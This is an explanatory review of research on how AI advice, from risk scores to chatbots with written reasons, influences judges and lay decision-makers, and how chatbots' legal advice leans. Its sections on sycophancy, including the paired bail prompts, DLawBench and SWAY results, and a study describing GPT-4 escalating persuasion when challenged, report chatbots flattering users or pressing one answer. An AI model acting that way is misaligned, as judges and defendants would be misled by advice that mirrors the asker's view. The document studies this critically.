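Recommendations can influence judges even without a computer prediction. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which are official tables that recommend a sentence based on the offence and the criminal record. People sometimes calculated a recommended sentence that was too high or too low, and these mistakes affected the sentences judges imposed.

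Giving people conflicting advice from a human and a machine tests more directly whether the source matters. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two online experiments that did this, with 1,735 and 1,731 Japanese adults. Participants imagined themselves as jurors in a murder case and rated the sentence they would choose on a scale from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). For half of the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence, and for the other half the recommendations were reversed.

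In two experiments, whether the human judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference to participants' ratings, although the researchers had expected people to side with the judge when a case called for sympathy. In the first experiment, some participants read about a woman who had killed her abusive husband, and others about a woman who was fed up with her chronically ill husband. In the second, some read about a man who had killed his terminally ill mother because she wanted to die, and others about a man who had killed his mother because he resented pressure to leave the house. Participants were much more lenient in the sympathetic versions, with average ratings of 3.4 against 5.2 in the first experiment and 3.6 against 6.0 in the second.

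Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may give equal weight to advice from a judge and an AI. But because the two always disagreed, the result would look the same if participants had ignored both. The experiments had no group without advice, which could have shown whether either recommendation influenced anyone. More than half of the participants failed at least one attention check, leaving only 787 and 860 people in the main analyses. Some earlier experiments found a preference for humans. In one by Hayashi and co-authors, mock jurors followed both human experts and AI, but relied more on the humans when they wanted a heavier sentence in more serious decisions.

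Jurors also differ from judges, who have professional experience to weigh against the advice and may have to defend their rulings to voters or a higher court. The participants had no such experience and faced no consequences, so the experiments could not show whether an AI's recommendation protects a judge from criticism as well as a human's does. Each adviser also gave them only a recommendation, with no reasons and no chance to ask questions.

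## Does advice in words sway people more than a number?

Adding written reasons to an AI's advice often makes people follow it more, including when it is wrong, and seldom makes their decisions more accurate. The effect varies with the task and the person deciding, and almost none of the evidence comes from judges.

A chatbot's advice usually differs from a risk score in four ways: it includes reasons, it is written in fluent prose, it allows back-and-forth, and the user chooses what to ask. An experiment that compares a chatbot with a number changes all four at once, so it can't show which one matters. Courts would want to know, because they could use some of these features without the others, for example by giving judges written reasons without a chat window.

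### A prediction without reasons

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a finding that algorithmic advice changed people's predictions 7% of the time. The figure comes from *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), in which Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi showed 103 American online workers short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, saw a computer's prediction, and answered again.

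After seeing the program's prediction, participants changed their answer in 390 of 5,150 cases (7.6%). But their first answer had already matched the prediction in 3,692 cases. In the other 1,458, they switched to the prediction 340 times (23%). They switched away from a prediction they had agreed with only 50 times. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well below the program's 68%.

In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study, the program's advice resolved a larger share of disagreements when it predicted a new crime (a net 80 of 309, or 26%) than when it predicted none (a net 210 of 1,149, or 18%). They conclude that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime, because participants moved in that direction twice as often as in the other. But participants were more pessimistic than the program, so they had far more chances to move towards leniency.

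In follow-up experiments, participants followed the advice more when they earned money for following it, but not when they earned money for correct predictions or learned after each case whether the advice had been right. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiments could have missed moderate effects.

This experiment is the usual baseline for "numeric" advice, but participants did not see a bare number. They read a sentence saying that the defendant "will" or "will not" commit a crime, and that the program was right for 68% of defendants. The low switch rate is therefore evidence about how people respond to advice without reasons, and doesn't show whether words sway them more than numbers. The rate may also have been low because the stated accuracy put people off, and because they could still see their first answer when they gave the second.

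Green and Chen ran similar experiments in 2019 on pretrial risk and loans. Their participants also did worse than the algorithm even with its help, and adding explanations did not improve their performance. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports that lay people in the pretrial experiments were more willing to raise their risk estimates to match the tool when the defendant was Black.

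### Adding reasons to a risk score

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) tested explanations of a model's pretrial score on 559 online participants. Each participant rated 30 real defendants' risk of committing a new crime on a scale from 0 to 10. Some had no help, some saw only the model's score, and the rest saw the score with one of four explanations. Two of the explanations listed facts that had pushed the score up or down, such as age or prior convictions. The other two, called counterfactual explanations, described changes to the defendant's record that would have produced a different score.

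The score alone closed 56% of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the model. With an explanation, the figure was between 38% and 54%, and none of the explanations did significantly better than the score alone. When the model was wrong, however, participants who saw a varied set of counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those who saw only the score. The other three explanations had no such benefit, so this may be a chance result.

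Counterfactuals did not work as intended when Yacoby and colleagues showed them to eight sitting state judges whose districts use the PSA. In video interviews of about an hour, the judges thought aloud while deciding hypothetical cases with a PSA report. They then saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have changed the recommendation, and could revise their decisions.

At first the judges took these changes for real facts. One saw a counterfactual in which a man had missed one court date instead of two and concluded that the record now showed one. Some judges revised their decisions because of this mistake. Once the interviewer explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges generally ignored the counterfactuals, since their job was to judge the actual person. Four of the judges had received extra training on how to use the explanations, but it made no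 difference.

The explanations were meant to show how sensitive the tool was. If one old missed hearing moves a recommendation by several levels, a judge might reasonably trust the tool less. One judge said a large jump would make them question "the underlying math". The others looked for information about the defendant, which a counterfactual doesn't contain. A study of eight judges with no comparison group can't show how common this misreading is, but it is a serious risk because a judge could detain someone over a hypothetical conviction.

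The interviews also suggest that conversation may have an advantage over a printed explanation, which can't respond to a reader's misunderstanding. The judges stopped relying on the false facts after a person answered their questions, and a chatbot could correct them in the same way if it detected the misunderstanding.

### Reasons in fluent prose

Language models present reasons in text that reads like an expert's opinion. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such text changes decisions. They recruited 320 American adults online. Half predicted whether people in old census data earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also read an explanation,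 which was neutral for one group, somewhat persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third.

Participants followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, possibly because the explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. Marusich and colleagues found this pattern of reliance in an analysis they had not planned in advance, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the overall rise in reliance.

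The explanations written in the most persuasive language did not sway people the most. People who read them relied on the advice less, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. They also took longer to decide. So removing forceful language from a chatbot's answers might do little to reduce its influence on judges.

Those comparisons test different styles of prose. Martens and co-authors ran a cleaner test of fluency in 2025, giving one group reasons as a chart and another group the same reasons as a story. According to a summary by Marusich and colleagues, about nine in ten lay users found the stories more convincing, and in one comparison the stories also helped users understand the model's reasoning much better. But the stories did not change how often users agreed with the AI. People's opinion of an explanation can therefore poorly predict its effect on their decisions.

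### A verdict with and without a rationale

The closest parallel to a judge reading a recommendation may be a field experiment on grant-style applications, reported in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They had 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screen 48 real entries to a global health competition and decide which should advance. The evaluators worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail verdict from GPT-4, or with both a verdict and a written rationale from GPT-4.

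Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI advice, with or without a rationale. Adding a rationale made no detectable difference when the AI advised passing an entry, or failing it on an objective criterion, meaning one that evaluators could check against facts. When the AI advised failing an entry on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

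The published accounts differ on whether following the advice improved decisions. The team's conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions and reports that both kinds of advice led to better screening than no AI, but that the rationale added no further benefit. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describes a later version of the paper, in which the bare verdict improved decisions but the verdict with a rationale did not. Evaluators who read a rationale rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced, and overruled the AI less often when it was wrong.

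Most of the AI's influence seems to have come from its verdict. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consulting firm Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54% without AI. If those figures are right, the verdict raised agreement by about 21 points and the rationale added almost nothing on average. The rationale mattered mainly for certain rejections.

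The split between objective and subjective criteria may also apply in courts. A judge can quickly check whether a deadline has passed. It is harder to check whether a defendant is dangerous or a witness is sincere, so a ready-made argument might carry more weight on those questions. But the evaluators were screening business ideas at an early stage, not deciding a defendant's case. The "correct" answer was also the opinion of just four experts, so some of the errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

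### Are trained professionals harder to sway?

Experts were no more resistant than non-experts in the MIT Solve experiment, but primary care physicians were more resistant than lay people in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Both groups diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some participants received only the AI's diagnosis, while others also read an explanation from a language model.

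DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, its explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and 14.6% without one. The explanations also often made lay people more confident in wrong answers.

Physicians were more likely to reject explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. Their accuracy rose by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference could be chance. The explanations did improve their calibration, which is how well their confidence matched their accuracy. This is the best evidence that written reasons can help a professional. A judge who knew which of her decisions were shaky could ask the lawyers for more argument or take a day to think.

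Professional training does not remove the problem. The physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study had images to check the AI's reasoning against, but other doctors have made mistakes when using a language model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions using a model that cited its sources. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that some of its answers and citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when they should not have.

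One explanation for these mixed results is the effort that checking takes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's reading-comprehension answer by studying its explanation or by doing the task themselves. Both were equally hard, and people accepted the answer without checking it. They are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. A physician can look again at the border of a mole in seconds, but a judge who uses a chatbot to avoid reading a defendant's whole file may have to read it anyway to check the chatbot's account of the defendant's history.

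People can also examine an explanation instead of the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of staff who planned nurses' shifts with AI advice. They looked less at the shift plan itself when explanations were on the screen. They said they valued the explanations, but they accepted the advice no more often and were no more confident. Three participants never noticed the explanations, so the design may have been too weak to change decisions.

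The most favourable result for accuracy is a small gain in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice drawn from several types of data. Natural-language explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, or between 2 and 4 percentage points depending on the format of the advice. When the AI was wrong, participants correctly overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a fall of nearly a third in the odds of a correct override. The researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If an AI is usually right, people who follow it more often will make more correct decisions even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

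The same arithmetic applies to newer models, which give wrong advice less often than the GPT-4 models in some of these experiments. Following their advice would do less harm on average, but their remaining mistakes may come with better arguments and be harder to catch.

### Adding back-and-forth

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested conversation more directly (XAI means "explainable AI"). Its 306 participants each decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then after seeing an AI's prediction, which was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including charts of which facts mattered most. A third got the same explanations from a simple chatbot with buttons and menus. A fourth used a version of that chatbot that steered them towards the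 facts they had said were most important to their first decision. The last group could type any question to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which chose among the same explanations and put the results into prose.

The table gives each group's average results. The middle column covers cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong.

| What participants saw | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
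|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 31% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 57% | 29% | 65% |
| Chatbot with buttons | 58% | 23% | 67% |
| Chatbot with buttons, steered to the user's own criteria | 57% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 57% | 11% | 63% |

Explanations nearly doubled how often participants switched their answers, whether they came from a dashboard or a chatbot. The dashboard mostly used charts, so explanations could sway people without fluent prose or a conversation. Participants who received explanations also gave up correct answers more often, and the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

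The GPT-4 group kept a correct answer only 11% of the time (middle column), significantly less often than the dashboard group. He and colleagues conclude that the language model amplified overreliance, and suggest that plausible explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. Their suggestion has some support, because the GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the other explanation groups at identifying which facts the AI relied on, even though it spent the most time on the tasks.

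That conclusion is less secure than the effect of explanations in general. The AI was wrong in only about three of the ten cases, and those cases counted only if the participant had been right, so each person's score depends on very few decisions. The GPT-4 group was also a follow-up that was not in the preregistered plan. Its score was not significantly different from those of the two button chatbots, so the experiment can't show that GPT-4's prose or its free questioning made matters worse than a simpler conversation would have.

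### What political persuasion can tell us

Studies of political persuasion are much larger and show a clearer advantage for dialogue. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reports experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. In one comparison, some participants discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them, while others read a 200-word message from the same model. The conversations moved opinions about 3 points further than the message did on a 100-point scale, an effect roughly 40% to 50% larger.

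This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of back-and-forth, because a conversation of several turns also contains more arguments and facts than a short message and takes up more of the person's attention. Marusich and colleagues cite other research in which static text was about as effective as dialogue when readers engaged with it closely. A long written memo might therefore sway a judge as much as a chat would.

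Shifts in political attitudes are also an uncertain guide to rulings. A participant who moves 3 points on a scale loses nothing and doesn't have to justify the change. A judge's decision affects a person in the room, usually follows opposing arguments, and may be reviewed by a higher court. The models in these experiments were also instructed to persuade, while a legal research tool normally has no instruction to favour one side.

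A small shift in opinion could still change some rulings. Suppose a judge detains anyone whose danger to the public she rates above 50 out of 100. If a chatbot's arguments raise her rating by 3 points in every case, the ruling stays the same for a defendant she would have rated 20 or 80. Only defendants she would have rated between about 47 and 50 are detained because of the advice. How many people that affects depends on how many cases are close, which can't be learned from political experiments. Those experiments do show that a conversation can shift opinions people already hold.

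Questioning a chatbot's advice may not reliably protect a judge from being swayed by it. The business school MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, describing GPT-4 and similar systems as "escalating persuasion when challenged". A judge who objects to a chatbot's answer might then get a stronger case for the same answer instead of a fair assessment of her objection. Other models may agree with the objection too readily, a problem known as sycophancy. In either case, the chatbot's reply is poor evidence of whether its original advice was right.

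### When the user chooses the question

Of the four features, researchers have tested the judge's choice of questions the least. A printed score covers the same factors in every case. A judge using a chatbot gets answers only to what she thinks to ask, so she may never see a consideration that would have changed her mind. She may also find an answer more convincing because it addresses her own doubt.

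He and colleagues came close to testing the second possibility with the chatbot that steered people towards their own criteria. It did not make participants significantly more or less reliant on the AI than the ordinary button chatbot did. But the program chose which of those criteria to raise, and the explanations covered only eleven facts about a loan applicant, whereas a legal question can leave out a whole line of argument.

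The GPT-4 group could ask anything, but its members also read different text from the other groups, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of the answers. A better design would let one participant question a chatbot and have another read the transcript. Both would see the same advice, so any difference between their decisions would come from taking part in the conversation. A third participant could ask the chatbot questions chosen by the researchers, which would help separate the effect of choosing the questions from the effect of holding a conversation.

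As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared the decisions of sitting judges who received a chatbot's advice on the outcome of a case with those of judges who received only a score or a bare recommendation. The Pakistani trial gave judges a chatbot but did not compare rulings, and Yacoby and colleagues interviewed eight judges who saw fixed explanations.

Participants in these laboratory experiments also only had to click an answer or give a rating, while a judge often has to explain her ruling. She might therefore find words more useful than a number. A risk score of 5 gives her little to put in that explanation, but a chatbot can supply several paragraphs in favour of one outcome, which makes that outcome quicker to reach and easier to defend than one she would have to justify herself. If this matters in practice, experiments without written decisions will understate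 how much conversational advice sways judges.

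## In which direction does a chatbot's legal advice lean?

Compared with judges, chatbots tend to apply legal rules more strictly and to give more uniform answers. Whether they lean toward leniency or severity depends on the model and its instructions, and often on which way the judge said she was leaning. The direction matters because advice can change a ruling only if it differs from what the judge would have decided alone.

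### Precedent and sympathy

The best-known comparison repeats an experiment on 31 American federal judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the same simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, while judges were swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried rewording the prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, with little success.

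The 31 judges were split across four versions, about eight per version, so a few different votes could have noticeably changed the judges' result. Researchers can run GPT-4o many times, but the results are evidence about only that model.

A follow-up tested a later GPT model on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's rules govern a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the model applied the correct rule every time. The study counts any departure from the law as an error, including those a judge may have made on purpose where the doctrine left her some discretion.

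### More lawful, or worse at judging?

One reading is that the model's decisions were better than the judges'. Sympathy had no legal bearing on the appeal, so a judge who responds to it treats people with the same legal claim differently. Advice from such a model would bring her decisions closer to the law.

In a passage quoted by Cynthia Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, Posner and Saran instead call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, and that few people would want students as judges.

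The comparison with students suggests that professional experience changes how people decide, but the change could be for the worse if experienced judges simply pay less attention to precedent. Neither experiment has an independent measure of good judging. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, what counts as good judging may depend on old disputes about what law is for.

The law often requires judges to consider personal circumstances at bail hearings and sentencing, so a model that follows the law closely should consider them too. A strict model would therefore not necessarily be harsh in these settings.

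How strictly a chatbot applies the law depends partly on its instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced legal rules against fairness. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide what was just. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what a judge would decide.

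Two judges who give the chatbot the same file may therefore get different answers if one asks what the law requires and the other asks what would be fair.

### Less spread between sentences

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, compared the sentences that 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those from repeated runs of versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study interprets this closeness to the average as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately.

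A model can score well on that measure by being consistent, even if it is consistently harsh. Suppose five judges impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average sentence is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always recommends 8 years differs from it by 2 years, so it counts as more accurate than the judges. But if the judges always followed the model, the average sentence would rise by 2 years.

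### What counts as reasonable

Many legal questions depend on what is "reasonable", which leaves a chatbot more room to lean one way. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, September 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 such questions, such as how long a traffic stop should take. The models' answers were broadly within the human range, but their spread differed significantly from the human spread on 20 questions, usually because the models' answers were closer together. For example, most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs.

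Several of the models' answers favoured the government more than people's did. The median model answer allowed 15 minutes for a traffic stop and 12 weeks before a criminal trial, compared with 12 minutes and 6 weeks among people. For detaining an immigrant before deportation, the models' median was 90 days and people's was 10 days. Some answers also favoured companies. The models' median for additional safety features was 5% of a car manufacturer's profits, compared with 15% among people, and the models allowed employers to keep a former employee from joining a competitor for twice as long as people did.

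The evidence for a general lean toward government and business is only suggestive. On other questions, the models tended to be stricter on government and business than people were, letting a city charge less for a demonstration permit and tolerating fewer data breaches at technology companies. The 90-day answer may also come from American immigration law, which gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. The models had to reply with a number and no reasoning, and they were compared with members of the public rather than judges, whose answers might have been closer to the models'.

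### Order, prestige and gender

A model that applies rules strictly can still be swayed by irrelevant details. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave six simplified Polish criminal cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 (from December 2025). Each case had a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence, and the researchers varied which came first. The models rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), either once at the end or once after each block. The human ratings used for comparison come from an earlier study of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

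| | Final rating, incriminating evidence first | Final rating, incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Both people and models rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last. This effect was much weaker in GPT-5.2 than in people. If GPT-4o had given a rating halfway through, its final rating was higher whichever order the evidence came in. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by about 0.3 points but did not remove it.

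A victim's suffering or a defendant's status can also affect a chatbot's advice. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models from 2025. The models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with a benchmark of 0.5 for people. In a discrimination case, they awarded roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, while people awarded about 3 times as much. An expert witness's university affected the models less than it affected people.

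Liu ran each prompt only ten times, and the answers varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so one extreme answer could account for much of its average. These results are better evidence that the models are unstable than of how biased each one is.

The evidence on gender is also preliminary. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026), presented in December 2025, tested four models on a Czech divorce. In one variant, one parent had repeatedly been violent to the other. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave the violent parent an average of about 2% of the parenting time if he was called Adam and 22% if she was called Eve. When "Parent1" and "Parent2" replaced the names, the parent in Adam's position got 15% and the one in Eve's got 5%. That reversal suggests that the names mattered. But each average comes from at most 20 runs with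 widely scattered answers, and the gap between Adam and Eve was among the largest in a study that tried nine such variants on each model.

### The side with the better advocate

A chatbot that reads both sides' briefs may lean toward the better-written one. A judge should be open to persuasion, but the outcome shouldn't depend mainly on who could afford the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, tested language models for this balance using 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so competent lawyers could disagree about the right answer.

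In *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, July 2026), four language models of varying quality acted as advocates, writing arguments for each side, and other models acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if the judge models responded only to the merits of the case. Instead, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge model.

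Nobody has run the same test on human judges, so they may be just as persuadable. Some of the effect is also desirable in close cases, because a good advocate may find a legal argument that a weak one misses. Still, the results make it more plausible that Judge Rodriguez's first AI draft favoured the side with more briefs, as he suspected.

A related weakness is that models can trust inaccurate documents. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) asked models about European Union law and gave them source documents with subtle changes, such as a wrong date for when a rule took effect. The models often trusted the altered documents even though the prompt allowed them to disregard misleading material, and larger models were more prone to do so. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier. If a party's brief misstates when a statute took effect, a chatbot could repeat the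 mistake in its advice to the judge.

### One bail case, two prompts

The judge can also sway the advice herself, because chatbots tend to agree with the view a user has shown (sycophancy). In an invented case, a 24-year-old man faces a burglary charge. He missed one court date two years ago, has a warehouse job, and lives with his mother.

Two judges consult a chatbot about the same file. One types, "I'm inclined to release him. He has a steady job and lives with family. Is release appropriate?" The other types, "I'm inclined to detain him. Burglary is serious and he has missed court before. Is detention appropriate?"

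The two prompts can lead to opposite advice, partly because each judge has mentioned only the facts that support her view. If the chatbot searches a case library by matching words, as Pakistan's JudgeGPT does, the search will tend to return passages about jobs and family ties for the first prompt, and about burglary and missed hearings for the second. The model then writes a reply that is likely given all of this text, including the judge's stated inclination. Its training has also rewarded answers that people approve of, and people often approve of being agreed with. The first judge may receive three paragraphs in favour of release, with supporting cases, while the second receives three equally polished paragraphs in favour of detention.

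Some difference between the replies is legitimate, because a judge who asks for arguments for release should get them. But the replies are sycophantic if the chatbot recommends release to one judge and detention to the other when neither has told it anything new about the defendant. Neither judge would notice, because each sees only her own reply.

*DLawBench* (June 2026), a test of legal consultations, found that models started from the client's version of events and then used real legal knowledge to support it. Such an answer is harder to recognize as flattery than a simple "you're right".

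*SWAY* (April 2026) measures sycophancy much as the paired prompts do, by nudging a model toward a view and then away from it. A score of zero means the nudge made no difference. On moral dilemmas, all six models scored above zero, from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for Mistral. On questions about which of two answers was better, Mistral averaged 1.35 and the lowest scorer, Claude Opus, scored 0.25. The exception was Claude Haiku on open debates, which scored slightly below zero because it tended to move away from views the user stated very firmly. None of these tasks involved legal rulings, but bail decisions also call for judgment on questions without a clear answer.

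A model does not always side with its user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026) describes sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves. When the same prompt also contained a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often sided with the source. A statute pasted into the prompt, even a false one, might therefore counteract the judge's lean.

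### Does agreement make users too confident?

Agreement from a sycophantic chatbot should hardly change a judge's confidence. Suppose she is 70% sure that release is right. A good colleague would agree with her 90% of the time when she is right and 20% when she is wrong. If the colleague agrees, she should become about 91% sure:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.91$$

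Now suppose a chatbot agrees with a judge 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. Replacing the colleague's 0.2 with 0.8 in the calculation gives only a 72% chance that she is right when the chatbot agrees. A judge who treats the chatbot like the colleague would be far too sure of herself, even though its advice never changed her ruling. She might then cut short the defence lawyer's argument.

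Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether sycophantic chatbots make users more confident. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Rathje and co-authors and by Sharma and co-authors, as evidence that sycophantic chatbots do. But in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), people discussed opinions with chatbots that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the chatbots. Discussing a topic for a few minutes may make people more certain whether or not the chatbot flatters them. Participants also felt less respected by the objective chatbot than by the others, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep chatbots somewhat agreeable.

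### One error in many courts

A fixed lean narrows the differences between judges, while sycophancy preserves them. Suppose three judges would sentence the same defendant to 12, 24 and 36 months, and each moves halfway toward the advice she receives. A sycophantic chatbot recommends whatever each judge had in mind, so the sentences stay at 12, 24 and 36. The defendant's sentence still depends on which judge he gets, and each judge now has a memo supporting the sentence she chose.

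A chatbot with a fixed lean recommends 36 months to all three judges. They impose 24, 30 and 36 months, so the gap between the most lenient and the harshest judge shrinks from 24 months to 12. This is fairer in one respect, because the sentence depends less on which judge hears the case. But the average sentence rises from 24 to 30 months.

If 24 months was the right sentence, the judges' original errors cancelled out. With the chatbot, the errors are smaller in total (18 months instead of 24), but they all make sentences too long. A study that measured only the size of judges' errors would show an improvement, even though defendants as a group would spend more time in prison.

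A shared error can also be harder to notice. When courts disagree, lawyers can point to the conflict and ask a higher court to settle it. If every court makes the same mistake, the mistake may look like settled practice. But a mistake that comes from one model is easier to correct once someone finds it, because changing the model or its instructions can fix the problem in every court that uses the model.

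How widely an error spreads also depends on whether courts use the same model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 answers about whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. Both models date from August 2025. If one state's courts adopted GPT-5 and a neighbouring state's courts adopted Claude Opus 4.1, judges might agree more with colleagues in their own state and less with those in the other.

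## What does the record on risk scores predict for chatbots?

The record on risk scores suggests that chatbots will change only a small share of rulings, mainly because judges will seldom ask them how to rule. The record is a poor guide to what happens when a judge does ask, especially if she has not yet formed a view.

The argument for expecting little change has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Risk scores have changed judges' decisions little on average.
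2. Chatbot advice resembles risk scores in the ways that determine how much advice changes decisions.
3. Chatbots will therefore change judges' decisions little.

### Have risk scores really changed so little?

The first premise is roughly right on average, but the same kind of tool can have much more influence in some conditions than in others. Kentucky's judges, for example, granted release without money bail markedly more often once the state recommended it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges who face competitive partisan elections, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. These judges may have become harsher before the election whatever the tool recommended.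 Either way, a study of the same judges in a year without an election would have missed the shift.

Some officials outside the courtroom almost always accept a risk tool's rating. Officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, which rates prison inmates' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time, according to a figure cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The high agreement does not prove that the tool influences officials, because they might have chosen the same ratings without it. But they see its rating first and then confirm or modify it, so they never have to record a judgment of their own.

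### Should the record reassure anyone?

Legal scholars worry that a human decision-maker will be a weak safeguard against bad advice. Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), in *Automation bias in public administration*, argue that the law treats decisions as either fully automated or human, and relies on the human to ensure fairness and quality. They think automation bias undermines this reliance. The news site Nukta reported that a Pakistani court has also listed automation bias among the dangers of AI in judging.

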